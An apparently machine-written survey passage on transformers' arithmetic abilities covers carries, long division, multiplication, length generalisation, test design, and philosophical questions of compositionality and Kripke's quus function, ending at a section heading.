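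People work out each quotient digit with a smaller procedure instead of learning a table of that size. They estimate the digit, multiply the divisor by it, subtract the result and check that the remainder is smaller than the divisor. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, write out 16777216 ÷ 256 in this way. In the third step, 1417 contains 256 five times and leaves 137. This requires multiplying 256 by 5, with carries, and subtracting 1280 from 1417, with borrowing. Each extra digit in the divisor lengthens both calculations at every step, and a longer dividend adds more steps.

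Qiu and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on division by multi-digit numbers. It got 1.2% of answers right when it wrote the quotient directly, and 83.9% when it first wrote out each quotient digit and remainder. The test problems were no longer than the training problems, so these scores measure how hard the division is at a fixed length and don't test extrapolation to longer numbers.

### Addition

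The steps in adding two numbers stay the same size however long the numbers are. Working from the right, one adds the two digits in a column and the incoming carry, writes the last digit of the total, and carries 1 if the total is 10 or more. The carry is always 0 or 1, so the 100 possible digit pairs give 200 cases in all. Shintani (2026) points out in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* that two-digit sums already contain all of them. Adding more numbers at once enlarges the step, since a column of four digits can produce a carry of up to 3.

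Column addition gives the units digit first, but people and language models usually write the leading digit first. In 147 + 255 = 402, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 9, which produces no carry by itself. But the units produce a carry, which turns the 9 into a 10 and sends a carry to the hundreds. A model therefore has to take the units into account before it can write the 4. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) says that this order requires the model to learn a global algorithm, whereas column addition needs only one column at a time.

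An exact method exists for this order too. A column that sums to 10 or more always produces a carry, a column that sums to 8 or less never does, and a column that sums to 9 produces one only if it receives one. To write a digit, one looks right to the nearest column that does not sum to 9, which determines whether a carry arrives. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, found signs of this three-way classification in small transformers they had trained on addition and subtraction of 5- to 15-digit numbers. Many of these models got more than 99.999% of answers right after the researchers added extra problems with long carries to the training data. Transformers can therefore learn to look ahead across a whole number, at least at lengths they have trained on.

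General language models have used a cruder method. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found that Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B did well on three-digit sums when the tens column determined the carry, but often got the first digit wrong when the tens digits summed to 9. They proposed that the models look one column ahead and guess when that column doesn't determine the carry. They calculated that this rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, and the models scored between 94.6% and 98.0%.

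The calculation treats the 19 possible column sums as equally likely, but 10 of the 100 digit pairs sum to 9, which lowers the prediction to 95%. Gemma scored 97% to 98%, somewhat better than the proposed rule would produce. The pattern of errors is stronger evidence for a short look-ahead than the match between the predicted and actual overall scores.

Writing the answer backwards removes the need to look ahead in addition and helps with multiplication, where carries also move to the left. In division the remainder moves to the right, so the ordinary order is more convenient. When Qiu and colleagues reversed the answers in a deeper transformer, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 99.9% on multi-digit multiplication but fell from 65.1% to 30.1% on division.

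### Why random numbers make weak tests

A test with random 100-digit numbers hardly tests long carries. In a random column, the digits sum to 9, and so pass on an incoming carry, with probability 0.1. They sum to 10 or more, and so start a carry, with probability 0.45. *Minimizing the number of carries in addition* (Alon, 2012) gives the matching formula for base *b*, (*b* − 1)/2*b*.

The probability that a carry starts in a given column and passes through at least *m* more is 0.45 × 0.1^*m*. A 100-digit sum has about 100 places where this could happen, so the expected number of such carries is about 45 × 0.1^*m*, which is 4.5 for *m* = 1, 0.45 for *m* = 2 and 0.045 for *m* = 3. If we treat the places as independent, about 99% of random 100-digit sums have a carry that passes through at least one more column, 36% have one that passes through at least two, and 4% at least three, so the longest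 run is usually one or two columns.

Extra length barely helps, because the numbers must be ten times longer to add one column to the typical longest run. Izsak and Pippenger (2008), in *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants*, use the same kind of count for binary numbers, where doubling the length adds one column. They trace the study of this question to a 1946 report by Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann on the design of electronic computers, which long carries would slow down.

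Adding 1 to a number made of 100 nines starts a carry in the units column, and the other 99 columns pass it on. A model that calculated each digit from its own column and the three columns to its right, ignoring any carry from further away, would get this sum wrong but would still get about 96% of random 100-digit sums entirely right.

Researchers have therefore built tests with long carries. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) used 50-digit sums whose carries ran across more columns than any in training. Models that wrote the answer backwards and models that wrote it forwards had both extended to longer sums with easy carries, but on this test the backwards models still did well and the forwards models failed completely. The paper also describes a way to sample training problems evenly, by first choosing the length of the carry run and then a random sum that contains it. *Shattered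 Compositionality* (2026) tested models that wrote their answers backwards on sums such as 999 + 999, in which every column carries. These models had trained on random numbers of up to three digits and stayed generally accurate, but their accuracy fell as the number of operands rose from two to four.

Random sums can also mislead when researchers analyse errors. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports that almost all failures on 20-digit sums involved at least three carries, two of them in a row. But a random 20-digit sum has about ten carries, so nearly all such sums fit this description, including those the model gets right. The wrong digits themselves are more informative. In the same analysis, wrong answers usually had only a few wrong digits, mostly the first and second, where a model writing from left to right has to look furthest ahead.

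Random selection weakens recombination tests for a similar reason. Shintani took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and held back a random 20%. A simple program that only looked up column results from the remaining 80% got every held-back sum right, because those sums still contained all 200 column cases. When Shintani instead held back particular pairs of units digits, the same program got none right. It got 85% right once it could also use the result of 8 + 7 for 7 + 8, which suggests that much of such a test depends on treating the two orders as equivalent.

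Division has its own shortcut when no test problem leaves a remainder, because the last digit of the dividend limits what the last digit of the quotient can be. If the dividend ends in 4 and the divisor is 6, for example, the quotient must end in 4 or 9. On long dividends, Qiu and colleagues' one-layer transformer got the last quotient digit right 90.5% of the time but the digit before it only 10.5% of the time, which is about chance. Exact-match scoring avoids rewarding this shortcut because every digit must be correct, while averaging accuracy over digits would overstate how well the model divides.

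### Multiplication

The schoolbook method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Two *n*-digit numbers therefore need *n*² digit products, which is 100 for ten-digit numbers and 2,500 for 50-digit ones.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the procedure column by column. If *aᵢ* and *bⱼ* are the digits, counted from the right starting at 0, then column *k* of the answer collects all the products *aᵢbⱼ* for which *i* + *j* = *k*, plus the carry from the column before. The last digit of that total goes into the answer and the rest becomes the next carry. For 47 × 38:

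- Column 0 is 7 × 8 = 56. Write 6 and carry 5.
- Column 1 is 4 × 8 + 7 × 3 + 5 = 58. Write 8 and carry 5.
- Column 2 is 4 × 3 + 5 = 17. Write 17, which completes 1786.

When two 50-digit numbers are multiplied, the middle column contains 50 products and its total can reach about 4,500, compared with about 900 for two ten-digit numbers. A model has to collect more products for each column and store a larger running total. Multiplying by a single digit avoids both problems, since each column has one product and the carry never exceeds 8.

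The *n*² products are specific to the schoolbook method, and other ways of multiplying take less work. Baliga and Kim (2026), in *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention*, studied transformers in which each attention head selects a limited number of earlier tokens instead of mixing information from all of them. They proved that the scratchpad such a model needs to multiply two *N*-bit numbers grows in proportion to *N*, and that a method based on the fast Fourier transform achieves this. The model that achieves it is a mathematical construction whose vocabulary and parameter count grow with *N*, so it doesn't show how one trained model could go from short numbers to long ones.

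The operation doesn't fix the distance between related digits either. When 47 × 38 is written on a single line, digits that contribute to the same column of the answer may be far apart, and the gaps widen as the numbers get longer. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, instead arranged the digit products of two binary numbers in a grid, so that every later step involved only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters, trained on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, learned the rule for updating a cell. Applied repeatedly, the rule gave correct products for every number tested, up to 4,096 bits. The *extrapolation factor*, the longest length handled at a stated accuracy divided by the longest training length, was 683.

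This shows that the long distances come from the layout, but it is weaker evidence that the network learned to multiply. Wei's program had already filled in all the digit products, and it also handled the repetition. The network only did the shifting and carrying. Repetition is hard for some designs. Transformers that Wei trained on the same grid also learned the single update perfectly, but they failed on longer numbers when they had to apply it many times.

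### What leaves the training range

The table below shows what happens when the numbers grow from 10 to 50 digits, for a model that reads the problem on one line, digit by digit, and writes only the answer.

| Quantity | Adding two numbers | Dividing one number by 6 | Multiplying two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10 → 50 columns | 10 → 50 digits | 100 → 2,500 digit products |
| Highest position in the sequence | 33 → 153 | 23 → 103 | 42 → 202 |
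| Distance between related digits | 11 → 51 | 13 → 53 | up to 20 → up to 100 |
| Columns a carry can pass through | up to 9 → up to 49 | no carry | up to about 20 → about 100 |
| Stored state | carry of 0 or 1, unchanged | remainder of 0 to 5, unchanged | total up to about 900 → 4,500 |
| Length of the answer | 11 → 51 | 10 → 50 | 20 → 100 |

An ordinary length split changes nearly all of these at once, so a low score isn't enough to identify which change caused the errors. Errors also have more chances to accumulate over more steps, even if the model handles every other quantity correctly. Better tests change one quantity and hold others fixed.

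Shintani tested the effect of position by writing the same two-digit sums with an extra zero, so that 49 + 07 became 049 + 007. This moved the digits to new places without changing the numbers or carries. A tiny transformer that got 92% of the sums right in the original layout got 0.08% right in the padded one. Adding padded sums to the training data raised its score on them to 44%, but it still got no genuine three-digit sums right when no carry reached the hundreds. The hundreds digit of the answer had been 0 or 1 in all its training problems, and the model appeared to treat that place as a marker for a carry. Two-digit sums therefore contain all 200 cases of column addition but don't show a model that the same cases apply in a new column.

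*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) separated the effect of carries from the effect of length by having models calculate 3*n* + 1 in different bases. In base 6, the carry that a digit passes on depends only on that digit, so a change at the right-hand end can affect only the next digit of the answer. In base 16, the carry that some digits pass on also depends on the carry they receive, so a change can travel further. Numbers are shorter in base 16, so base 16 should be easier if length is the obstacle. But base 6 was easier for the models, and across the bases the difficulty followed carry propagation closely and length only weakly.

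Dividing the same long numbers by 5 and by 6 would offer a similar comparison, because it would change how far information has to travel but not the number of steps or the layout. When the divisor is 5, the remainder after each step depends only on the digit just read, because 10 times the previous remainder is a multiple of 5. Each quotient digit then depends on just two neighbouring digits. When the divisor is 6, changing the first digit of a 50-digit dividend can change the last digit of the quotient.

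### Arithmetic as circuits

*Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization* (Ito, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general way to measure such differences. It represents an arithmetic expression as a circuit, whose input numbers pass through gates that add or multiply two values. The *size* of the circuit is its number of connections, and its *depth* is the longest path from an input to the output. The circuit for (2 + 3) × 4 has size 4 and depth 2.

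In this scheme, a systematicity test keeps the circuit's size and depth fixed and changes the numbers or the operations, while a productivity test uses larger or deeper circuits. Summing more numbers requires a larger circuit. But the sum of two 50-digit numbers has the same circuit as 2 + 3, one gate with two inputs, so adding numbers with more digits, the most common length test in arithmetic, would not count as a productivity test. Ito and colleagues note that their circuits leave out operations that long addition needs, such as carrying. Counting gates also can't determine whether the extra digits bring anything new in meaning.

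If the circuit shows individual digits, its size grows with the length of the numbers. Its depth depends on the method. Carrying from right to left makes a chain of steps as long as the number. With the three-way classification that Quirke and colleagues describe, one can instead combine neighbouring columns in pairs, then those pairs in pairs, and so on, which takes only six rounds for 64 columns. *Faith and Fate* (2023), which measures arithmetic problems by such graphs, also defines width, roughly the number of values a model must track in parallel.

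According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a model with a scratchpad can work through a circuit one gate at a time, in a number of steps proportional to the circuit's size (its number of gates). A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it answers, can work through all the gates at one level together, so the number of loops it needs matches the circuit's depth (its number of levels). For addition, a scratchpad that records every column must grow in proportion to the number of digits, while a looped model could in principle need only a few extra loops.

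### A test of long division in small transformers

Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained models first on Wikipedia text and then on arithmetic problems with scratchpads. The models had about 10.6 million parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. Performance on division rose from 4.0% to 86.7%, but the models failed completely on longer addition.

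An earlier scratchpad for division required the model to guess large parts of the quotient. Kasliwal replaced it with the digit-by-digit method. In Kasliwal's example, 3024 ÷ 6, the model writes "Take 30", divides by 6, records the remainder, brings down the next digit and continues. Kasliwal also changed the order of training so that addition and multiplication tables came before division.

The two percentages come from different tests. The 4.0% is one correct answer out of 25 division problems. The 86.7% is 260 correct answers out of 300 problems with single-digit divisors on a later test. On the original 25 problems, the same kind of model with the new method got 14 right, or 56%, which is still a large gain. On the later test, it got only 9.4% of problems with two-digit divisors right, and 32.6% of all division problems.

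The drop from one-digit to two-digit divisors is consistent with the step itself becoming harder. The last stage of training included about 22,500 division problems, enough to cover the 440 combinations for one-digit divisors many times over but to give only thin coverage of the 49,050 for two-digit divisors. In the scratchpad, the model must also multiply a two-digit divisor and subtract the result without writing out any carries or borrows.

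Kasliwal applied a length split only to addition and subtraction, so none of these division scores comes from one. The models trained on numbers up to 999. After further training, the same model got 510 of 514 sums in that range right, but none of the 486 sums with four-digit numbers. Kasliwal attributes the failures mainly to positional encoding and to the model's inability to carry digits across longer sequences.

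The design of the scratchpad offers a simpler explanation. For 482 + 357, the model writes 400 + 300 + 80 + 50 + 2 + 7, then 700 + 130 + 9, then 839. A four-digit sum needs terms such as 1000 and 2000, but no training sum split an operand into thousands. The model had seen four-digit numbers in answers and in division problems, but this use of them was new. It also has to add four numbers in the last step instead of three. In subtraction, where the model got 8 or 9 of 483 four-digit problems right, the scratchpad labels its columns "ones", "tens" and "hundreds", so a fourth column needs a label that the training problems never used.

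Tokenisation adds to the difficulty. Kasliwal's models used the vocabulary of GPT-2, in which many two- and three-digit numbers are single tokens, while four-digit numbers break up irregularly. A model that has learned to split the token for 482 into 400, 80 and 2 can't simply do the same with the last three digits of 1482, because they may no longer be one token. Kasliwal acknowledges this as a plausible cause of the collapse.

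Either problem could make a model score zero even if it can repeat familiar steps, so the score is weak evidence of whether it can. A cleaner test would give every digit its own token and write each column on its own line with its carry, using the same words for every column. A fourth digit would then add one more line of a kind the model had already seen.

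## Does a longer problem involve anything new in meaning?

A model that has learned to add ten-digit numbers has never seen 50-digit numbers, but it has seen every digit, column total and carry needed to add them. An expression has *semantic novelty* if its meaning, or the way its meaning is built, is new, rather than just its size. A longer numeral has a new meaning, but so does almost any numeral missing from the training data. The longer numeral's meaning is usually built in a familiar way, unless the model treats each digit position as a separate case.

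### Four kinds of newness

Suppose a model trains on sums of numbers up to 999, with one token for each digit. A test problem can be new to it in four ways.

- *A new string.* The model has never seen 0537 if no training number began with a zero, though it may know the same number well as 537.
- *A new thing denoted.* If the researcher removes only 537 from the training data, 537 is a number the model has never met. Its digits are still familiar in those places from numbers such as 536 and 427.
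- *A new part, or a familiar part in a new role.* If the researcher removes every sum in which any number, including the answer, has a 5 in the hundreds place, the model still knows the digit 5 but has never seen it stand for hundreds.
- *A greater computational load.* A sum of two four-digit numbers has an extra column to work through.

A problem can be longer without being new in meaning. Writing a zero in front of a number doesn't change the number, and doing the same sum a hundred times only adds work. Models can still fail on such problems. The tiny transformer that Shintani trained on sums like 49 + 07 failed on 049 + 007. The dispute is over whether a new number is enough to make a problem new in meaning, or whether the problem must also contain a new part, role or rule.

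### Is a new number a new meaning?

The case for novelty starts from the rule that gives a numeral its value. If *n* is a string of digits and *d* is one more digit, then

value(*nd*) = 10 × value(*n*) + *d*

For example, value(537) = 10 × value(53) + 7. The value of a 50-digit numeral depends on the value of a 49-digit numeral that is also new to the model, so even the intermediate values are new. People also originally wanted productivity to explain how we express new things. In a passage that Kim quotes, Frege marvelled that someone can put a thought into words for the first time and be understood by a listener to whom the thought is entirely new.

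The argument against novelty is that the same ten digits and the same rule apply at any length. A ten-digit numeral takes nine applications of the rule and a 50-digit numeral takes 49. The numbers in a longer problem may be new, but so are nearly all the numbers in an ordinary ten-digit test. There are nine billion ten-digit numbers, and a training set of a million sums can contain at most three million of them, counting the answers, or about 0.03%. A model that passes the ten-digit test has therefore handled new numbers, so their novelty can't explain why it fails at 50 digits.

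That seems right, but "Mary loves John" has no new part or rule either. A listener who understands "John loves Mary" already knows all three words and how to combine them. If the absence of new parts and rules counts against the longer numeral, it should also count against this standard example of systematicity. It should count even more against 47 + 38, because the model has encountered its value, 85, many times.

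Recombination gives familiar parts new roles or new partners. In "John loves Mary", Mary is the one loved, and in "Mary loves John" she is the one who loves, so the second sentence tests whether a listener who knows the first has a meaning for "Mary" that works in both places. Adding digits to a numeral doesn't obviously do anything similar, so whether a longer problem involves anything new in meaning depends on whether the extra digits have new roles.

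Arithmetic allows two answers, depending on how numerals are interpreted. Under the rule above, each digit after the first has the same role, which is to extend the numeral before it. Schoolchildren learn a different rule, in which each place has its own value and the numeral means the total. A numeral has the same value under both rules. But under the place-value rule, the first digit of a 12-digit numeral stands for hundreds of billions, a role that no digit has in sums of ten-digit numbers. Kim's account of compositionality explains why neither answer is simply correct. The principle refers to parts and ways of combining them, but only a particular theory of the language specifies what these are. For a trained model, the answer depends on which rule it has learned, if either.

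Repeating a rule can also be new to a model. A model trained only on two-digit numerals has seen the rule applied once, and nothing in its training shows that the rule can be applied to its own result. Going from one application to two therefore changes how the meaning is built, in a way that going from nine to 49 does not. The visual task gCOG posed this difficulty because its training instructions never placed one condition inside another.

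### Repeated words, clauses and symbols

If "very tall" means tall even among tall people, then "very, very tall" means tall even among the very tall, and each further "very" raises the standard by the same rule. In practice, few people would distinguish six "verys" from seven, so later repetitions probably add little but emphasis. Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, gives a close parallel in which people who know that "super-" turns one adjective into another can understand "super-good", "super-super-good" and so on without limit. Someone who has only heard a single "very" also needs evidence that it can repeat, because some modifiers can't, such as the "-er" in "taller".

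Adding conjuncts is the classic example of an unbounded ability. Russin and colleagues explain that anyone who understands a sentence, a further clause and the word "and" should also understand them joined together. "Ann sang, Bob danced and Carol slept" says more than any of its clauses, so its meaning is new. But a listener can check whether it is true one clause at a time, remembering only whether every clause so far was true, which takes no more storage than the carry in addition.

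In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from 2024, whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive, which amounts to a long series of claims joined by "and". They also tried telling the model to assume that the answer is yes, read from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. This helped on short and moderately long sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on longer ones. The longer sequences had no new part or rule, so the model must have failed for some other reason.

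Nested clauses are harder to separate. Whether the cat is on the mat doesn't determine whether Mary doubts that John believes it is. To work out what Mary doubts, the reader first has to work out what John is said to believe. The case for novelty is strongest at the first embedding, which lets a speaker describe a thought about the cat instead of the cat, and later embeddings repeat the pattern. How much memory load they add depends on word order. In a chain of "believes that" clauses, each verb comes straight after its subject, but in "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved" the reader has to remember three nouns before reaching any verb.

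Copying a string such as "q7xk" doesn't require composing meanings, however long the string is, because the symbols needn't stand for anything. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (Lewis, Ghani and colleagues, 2025) precisely defines this kind of independence from what the symbols are, using list reversal as an example. Replacing each item with another and then reversing the list gives the same result as reversing first and replacing afterwards. Copying has this property too. If a model can't copy a 50-digit number, new meaning can't explain the failure, and the same problem would probably stop the model from adding such numbers.

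Whether a new number needs a new symbol or word depends on the notation. Going from 999,999 to 1,000,000 requires no new symbol in digits, but in words it requires "million", which nobody could work out from the smaller number words. "One million" is also much shorter than the words for 999,999, although 1,000,000 is longer in digits. Kasliwal's subtraction scratchpad had a similar problem, since a fourth column needed a new label.

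### Joining problems that a model can already solve

Raunak, Kumar and Metze (2019) argued in *On Compositionality in Neural Machine Translation* that longer sentences alone are not an adequate test of productivity. A long sentence may contain words that depend on other words far away, which is a different difficulty from applying known rules more often. They proposed joining two sentences that a model already translates well separately, so that the correct translation is the two separate translations in order.

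They trained a recurrent network to translate German into English. On a sample of 100 translations, it had a BLEU score of 30.19, on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference translation. When they joined the sentences in pairs, the score fell to 27.50. They traced the problem to the encoder, the part of the network that reads the German. They used a small extra network to identify the first sentence's words from the encoder's state, and measured its accuracy with an F1 score, which combines how many of the words it finds with how many of its guesses are right. Using the state at the end of the first sentence, it scored 33.4 out of 100. Using the state at the end of the pair, it scored 26.8 for the same words. Reading the second sentence had apparently made the encoder lose information about the first.

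This may not explain the whole drop, because the network also had attention, which let it use the earlier states directly while translating. Training the encoder beforehand to retain the words of its input did raise the score on sentence pairs, from 24.5 to 26.4 in a separate comparison. The unfamiliar format of the pairs may also have contributed, since a network trained mainly on single sentences could learn to stop at the first full stop.

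Arithmetic problems can be joined in the same way. In 4126 + 3513, no carry passes from the right half to the left, so one can add 41 + 35 and 26 + 13 separately and write the answers side by side as 7639. Dividing 30241812 by 6 also splits in the middle, because 3024 leaves no remainder. The quotient is 0504 followed by 0302. The joined problems contain new numbers but require no new step. A model that can do both halves but fails on the whole probably has trouble with length itself, for example in keeping track of which digit comes next.

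### Does a longer sentence put a word in a new position?

Vegner and colleagues connect length with meaning more directly by conjecturing that a learner with only weak systematicity, the lowest of Hadley's three levels, can't be productive.

| Level | What training contains | What the learner can then handle |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" | "Mary loves John", where each word has a position it has had before |
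| Quasi-systematic | "Mary loves Jim" and "John knows that Jim loves Mary" | "John knows that Mary loves Jim" |
| Strong | "Mary" only as the one loved | "Mary" as the one who loves, in simple sentences and embedded clauses |

Hadley thought strong systematicity came closest to human ability. According to Kim, Hadley's 1994 review found no network that had it. Hadley and a co-author claimed in 1999 to have built one, but Frank and colleagues later argued that it was a classical symbolic system, because its designers had given it explicit structured representations.

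The conjecture relies on the premise that a sentence of a new length must have at least one word in a new syntactic position. As stated, this is false. Suppose the training data includes "The old man saw Mary" and "John saw the young woman", and the longest sentence has five words. "The old man saw the young woman" has seven, but every word is in a syntactic position it had in training, so a weakly systematic learner could understand the sentence.

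A weaker version of the conjecture still holds. If a word's position is its place in the whole sentence, a finite set of training sentences contains only finitely many positions. A sentence that uses only those positions can't have more words than there are positions. A weakly systematic learner could therefore handle sentences somewhat longer than those in training, but not indefinitely long ones.

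Even this limit disappears if position is relative. Suppose a model learns to divide by 6 from dividends of up to five digits and then has to divide a 50-digit number. No digit in training was twelfth from the left, so the twelfth digit's absolute position is new. But each step of the division depends only on the current remainder and the next digit, and the training problems contain all 60 pairs of remainder and digit. Every digit in the long number therefore has a familiar relative position. A weakly systematic learner that keeps track of the remainder and its place in the number could divide a number of any length.

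So the conjecture holds for learners that use absolute positions and fails for those that use relative ones. The same distinction explains the earlier disagreement about digits. If a model has learned a separate role for each place, a longer number involves something new in how its meaning is built, but a model that has learned one repeatable step only has to apply it more times.

### Productivity without systematic rules

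Success on longer inputs doesn't show that a model has systematic rules. Baroni points out that productivity does not entail systematic compositionality, and mentions Charles Hockett's conjecture that people at an early stage of language made new expressions by blending unanalysed wholes in inconsistent ways. They could have kept producing new expressions even though no part kept the same meaning from one expression to the next.

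Kim reports a similar argument from Peter Pagin and Dag Westerståhl. Someone could produce unlimited new sentences by stringing words together, so a theory needs to explain why listeners interpret them in much the same way. Even this requires only some procedure for computing meanings, which need not be compositional. Productivity therefore doesn't entail compositionality, though compositionality may be the best explanation of it.

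Baroni's evidence is more about new sentences in general than about longer ones. A recurrent network trained on Wikipedia text could usually tell whether a verb agreed with its subject in nonsense sentences, where meaning gave no help. In Italian, it was right 85.5% of the time, and people were right 88.4% of the time. But similar networks failed the recombination tests in SCAN. The table-lookup tests of Csordás and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In these, the Neural Data Router solved longer chains of functions but scored only 34% in one test of new pairings.

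### Quus and the limits of a finite test

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke invented a function called quus:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out Kripke's sceptical argument. Someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that this person has always meant quus by "plus" and should therefore answer 5. Kripke calls the suggestion wild, but asks what fact about the person rules it out. Their past answers don't, because those answers fit both functions. Mentally stating a rule doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the rule in the same way. The sceptic concludes that there is no such fact.

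A length test has a version of this problem. Let quus-50 be a function that agrees with addition for numbers of up to 50 digits and gives 5 for anything longer. If a model adds 50-digit numbers correctly, it isn't computing quus-49, but it could be computing quus-50. Testing it at 100 digits would rule out quus-50 but not quus-100. Tests also use only a sample of the possible sums. If a model gets a thousand random 50-digit sums right, its error rate on such sums is probably below about 0.3%, but it could still be computing a function that goes wrong only on rare cases, such as sums with very long runs of carries.

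Kripke also gave a version in which quus differs from addition only when the numbers are too large for the person to have any disposition to add them, so no test could expose the difference. Many transformers have a comparable limit, because they accept only a limited number of tokens. No test of such a model's answers could distinguish addition from a function that differs only on sums too long for the model to accept.

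The principle of compositionality allows a rule whose effect changes at a certain depth of nesting. Kim quotes an example from the linguist David Dowty, a rule that makes a sentence negative if its clauses are nested fewer than seven deep and affirmative otherwise. The rule determines the meaning from the parts and their arrangement, as the principle requires, although Dowty adds that no linguist would consider it for a moment.

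Philosophers have tried to explain why addition is the better interpretation. David Lewis argued that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding is "worse by a disjunction" and so less natural. Paul Boghossian objected that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Jared Warren appealed instead to a stable disposition to answer with the sum in normal conditions. The encyclopedia entry objects that someone could have that disposition while meaning a quus-like function and making mistakes in computing it.

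Lewis, Ghani and colleagues give a mathematical answer for some functions on lists. They add the assumption that removing all items of a certain value gives the same result whether we do it before or after applying the function. Suppose we know only that reversing [2, 3] gives [3, 2], and we want the result for [2, 4, 3]. Removing the 4 leaves the known example, so 3 must come before 2 in the answer. Since the particular values don't matter, the other pairs must also change order, with 4 before 2 and 3 before 4. The answer can only be [3, 4, 2], and the same reasoning works for a list of any length.

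The assumption excludes functions that depend on absolute position, such as one that repeats the third item three times. It also excludes addition, because a function that satisfies the assumption can only return items from its input. In 47 + 38 = 85, the answer contains a 5, which appears in neither 47 nor 38. Lewis, Ghani and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptic could question the assumption.

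### Quus and neural networks

For a neural network, one can separate Kripke's problem about meaning from the question of what the network computes. The researcher has already decided that the task is addition, so 125 is the right answer to 68 + 57. It is still uncertain which function the training produced, and that function is sometimes rather like quus. Barman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on sums of up to 15 digits. It got 94.4% right within that range but 0.1% at 16 and 17 digits. If the extra digits had only added more chances for error, it would still have scored over 90%. A larger model, Lucie-7B, was trained on up to 30 digits, and its accuracy fell from 98.6% within that range to 13.6% at 31 and 32 digits and 2.3% at 33 and 34.

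Barman and colleagues take these collapses as evidence that the models learned patterns tied to the training range instead of the rule. They also concede that the test measures both whether a model can represent longer numerals and whether it can apply the addition procedure to them. A model that had learned the procedure but couldn't read a 16-digit number would fail in the same way.

Their other experiment gave general-purpose models a rule for column addition and asked them to write out every step. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, released in 2025, fell from 90% at five digits to 39% at 35 digits. A constant error rate per step would have reduced it to about 48%, so much of the decline could come from having more steps to carry out. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to zero, compared with about 25% if its error rate had stayed constant. Neither model was reliable at the longer length, even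 with the rule.

According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), correct answers can't show that a machine follows the rule of addition. A machine can match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule, because following a rule means taking part in a practice where others can evaluate and correct one's performance. On this view, a longer test can't help, and a pocket calculator doesn't follow the rule either. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) also answers the quus problem by appealing to the social norms of language. This social account of rule-following may be reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone predict whether a model will get a 60-digit sum right.

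In the blog post *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* (2025), a philosophy teacher approaches the question more practically, through how schools test multiplication. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model from 2024, multiplied four-digit numbers perfectly but got only 69.2% right when multiplying six-digit by eight-digit numbers. A nine-year-old who could do the four-digit problems would pass a school test, and nobody would set the longer ones. Teachers give credit for the right method, even with a few slips, because the method applies at any length. The writer doubts that a model's scratchpad can serve the same purpose, since the written steps may not have produced the answer. Results from Barman and colleagues support this doubt, since only 24 of the 90 five-digit sums that Qwen3-32B got right came with correct steps.

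Examining the network's internal workings could provide better evidence. If researchers found that it applied the same operation to every column, they would have reason to expect success beyond the tested lengths. They would still need to check that it could find each column and carry out enough steps.

### How to test length and meaning separately

To separate length from novelty in meaning, a researcher first has to specify what counts as a part, a role and a rule. For addition, the parts might be digits and carries, and the rule might be how to add a single column. The training problems should use one token per digit and have many columns, so that the model trains on repeated uses of the rule. They should also start at varied places in a long sequence, so that every digit appears at every position the test will use. Finally, the researcher keeps one pairing, such as 7 above 8, out of training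 but includes 8 above 7.

After training on sums of up to ten digits, the following tests would separate most of the difficulties.

| Test | What is new |
|---|---|
| Ten-digit sums of unseen numbers | The numbers |
| Ten-digit sums with 7 above 8 once | The numbers and a pairing |
| Copying 50-digit numbers, after learning to copy ten-digit ones | The length and the numbers, with nothing to calculate |
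| 50-digit sums made of five ten-digit sums, with no carry between them | The length and the numbers |
| The same 50-digit sums with 7 above 8 once | The length, the numbers and a pairing |
| 50-digit sums with carries through more than ten columns | The length, the numbers and how far a carry travels |

The held-out pairing should appear exactly once in each problem that tests it, whatever the length, because random long sums would contain it more often. The researcher should also score the column containing the pairing separately, because exact match would penalise the long sums for mistakes in their other 49 columns. If the pairing reduces accuracy in its column by the same amount at 10 digits and at 50, length and recombination are probably separate difficulties. A much larger reduction at 50 digits would suggest they interact.

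None of these tests shows whether the model treats a digit in a new place as a new part. To find out, the researcher could train another copy of the model on numbers that never have a 5 in the hundreds place, then test it on numbers like 537. If it fails, it has probably learned the digits separately for each place, so any longer number will contain parts it has never learned.

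## Why do transformers fail on numbers longer than those they were trained on?

Before attributing a failure on long numbers to length, researchers need to check that the model learned the operation on short ones. A model that adds ten-digit numbers almost perfectly but gets eleven-digit ones wrong has learned something that doesn't extend to longer numbers, whereas one that can't multiply four-digit numbers after training on them has failed to learn even at the training length. Several causes can produce the failure to extend, and most experiments don't separate them.

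### Learning an operation and extending it

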